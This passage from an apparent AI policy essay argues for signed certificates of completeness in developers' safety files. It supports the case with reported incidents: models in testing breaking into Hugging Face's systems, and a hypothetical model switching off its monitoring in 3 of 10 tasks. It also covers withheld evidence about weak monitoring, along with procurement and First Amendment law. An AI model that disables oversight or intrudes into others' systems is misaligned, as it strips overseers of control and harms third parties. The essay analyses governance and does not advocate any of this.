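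This case exposes two weaknesses in the draft. The 15 days start when the company learns something, so a company that rarely reads its logs gets more time. Requiring a new certificate every six months would help, because it would cover all information reasonably available by then. The draft also does not require the company to notify the police, since corrections go to the regulator and the readers of the card. A separate rule should require developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems a model has interfered with.

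When Anthropic wrote its August risk report, it already had the examples behind METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, but it withheld them from the report. On October 20, the public learned from a review by Jurkovic and colleagues that the examples mattered, but it still hasn't seen them.

Anthropic would not have breached the part of the certificate about the file, assuming it gave the regulator everything it gave METR. But the public report was probably not a fair summary on monitoring. Marking the gaps wouldn't have fixed this, because readers who see a redaction can't tell whether it makes the monitoring look better or worse. Anthropic could have kept the examples private and added a sentence such as "Examples we are withholding show that our monitoring is weaker than the evidence here suggests."

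The omission should count as significant. The strength of monitoring is a main subject of the report, and someone deciding whether to rely on the report would want to know about the examples even if the overall rating stayed the same. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the omission wasn't significant because METR agreed with its overall conclusion that the risk was low, and a regulator might accept that defence.

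**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing. If OpenAI hadn't released them, a release certificate would not yet apply, but OpenAI would have to include the incident in the safety file for any later release. A certificate for internal use would have covered the models sooner. If OpenAI had signed one before the break-in, it would have had 15 days after learning of the break-in to correct the certificate. Its July 21 disclosure would then have been late only if it had learned of the break-in before July 6.

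The incident surprised officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A confidential correction to the file could have reached a regulator before OpenAI was ready to publish, but 15 days is too long to wait during an ongoing attack. For serious incidents, a shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, should replace the one in the draft.

In September, OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. Readers can't tell whether it had others. A signed statement that these were all the reports that met a published standard would settle that, even if OpenAI kept most of the details private.

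### Ways to adopt it

A developer could sign the certificate without waiting for a law. Anthropic wrote in September that it was setting up a regular process for reporting on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It could attach to each report a signed statement that it had included everything that met the criteria.

That statement would have legal force even though nobody required it. Under *Macquarie*, investors can't sue over pure silence, but if a company certifies that it has left out nothing important, an important omission makes the certificate false. Investors could then sue if they could prove a loss and at least recklessness. California could also seek a fine if the omission concerned catastrophic risk. Because of this liability, a company's lawyers would probably advise it not to sign.

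Developers might need something in return. Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who opt in. Those developers would get protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A certificate of completeness could be one of the conditions for this protection. But a developer with this protection has less reason to look for ways its customers could do harm, so it should lose the protection for any danger it left out of its file.

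Insurers could also ask for the certificate. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. An insurer would therefore want to see the full file before setting a price. It could refuse to pay the developer if the file was incomplete, but it should still have to compensate the victims.

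A government agency could require the certificate in its contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends adding audit requirements to public procurement, with the strongest ones for uses such as health and defence. Agencies have started asking AI suppliers for more information, though mostly about political bias. Under White House guidance, they may request information such as bias evaluations and red-teaming details, according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

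The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has proposed a broader clause. It would let the government test a supplier's AI for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing how it tests, as Subject to Inquiry (2026) explains. Contractors would also have 30 days after winning a contract to disclose the AI systems they use, including how the developer trained them and what their limitations are. The law firm Baker Botts warns that this could expose trade secrets, and that if the leading developers refused these terms, the government would have to buy from less capable ones.

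A certificate clause could avoid some of this by letting an auditor hold the file. It should also require the file before the contract starts, since an agency that learns of a danger 30 days later may already be using the model. A 1996 procurement law generally bars agencies from adding new certification requirements to their purchasing regulations unless a statute calls for them or a senior official approves a written justification. Agencies could therefore start requiring certificates without Congress, but they would need an approved justification.

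Only a statute would bind a developer that doesn't want government customers and has something to hide. The simplest approach for Congress would be to amend the FRONTIER Act, which already has an outside verifier certify that its report omits no material information. The amendment could make the developer sign a matching certificate about what it gave the verifier. A statute could also set the penalties, protect employees who report omissions and give auditors a right to records. But Congress may take years, so agencies and willing developers should try the certificate first and fix its wording before it becomes compulsory.

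### Can the government compel these statements?

Developers could challenge such a statute under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has accepted similar arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court reached the same conclusion about a law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. California pointed out that those reports would stay confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied. A developer could therefore object to the safety file even if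 only a regulator read it.

The best reply is that the draft requires facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a business's advertising, if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2014 another appeals court applied the same standard to labels showing which country meat comes from, so a disclosure requirement can serve purposes other than preventing deception. Companies have also had to disclose facts to investors and the EPA for decades.

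Larkfield would have to report that its model switched off monitoring in 3 of 10 tasks, but not that the model is dangerous. The laws in the two California cases required companies to take positions on disputed questions, such as what counts as hate speech or what might harm a child.

But the draft still requires Larkfield to judge which facts a prudent evaluator would consider significant and whether its card is a fair summary. Larkfield could also argue that AI risk is too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply. Congress could reduce the legal risk by listing the main records that belong in the file, such as test runs and incident logs, and using the "prudent evaluator" test only for what the list misses. It could also replace the fair-summary clause with a ban on misleading system cards, since the government has more freedom to punish misleading commercial statements than to dictate new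 statements. If a court struck down one part, the rest could survive.

A contract clause is easier to defend, because the government can usually decide what information it needs about something it is buying. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use conditions on its funding to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. An agency should therefore ask Larkfield for a certificate only about the model it is buying. A voluntary certificate avoids the objection, because nobody forces the developer to sign.
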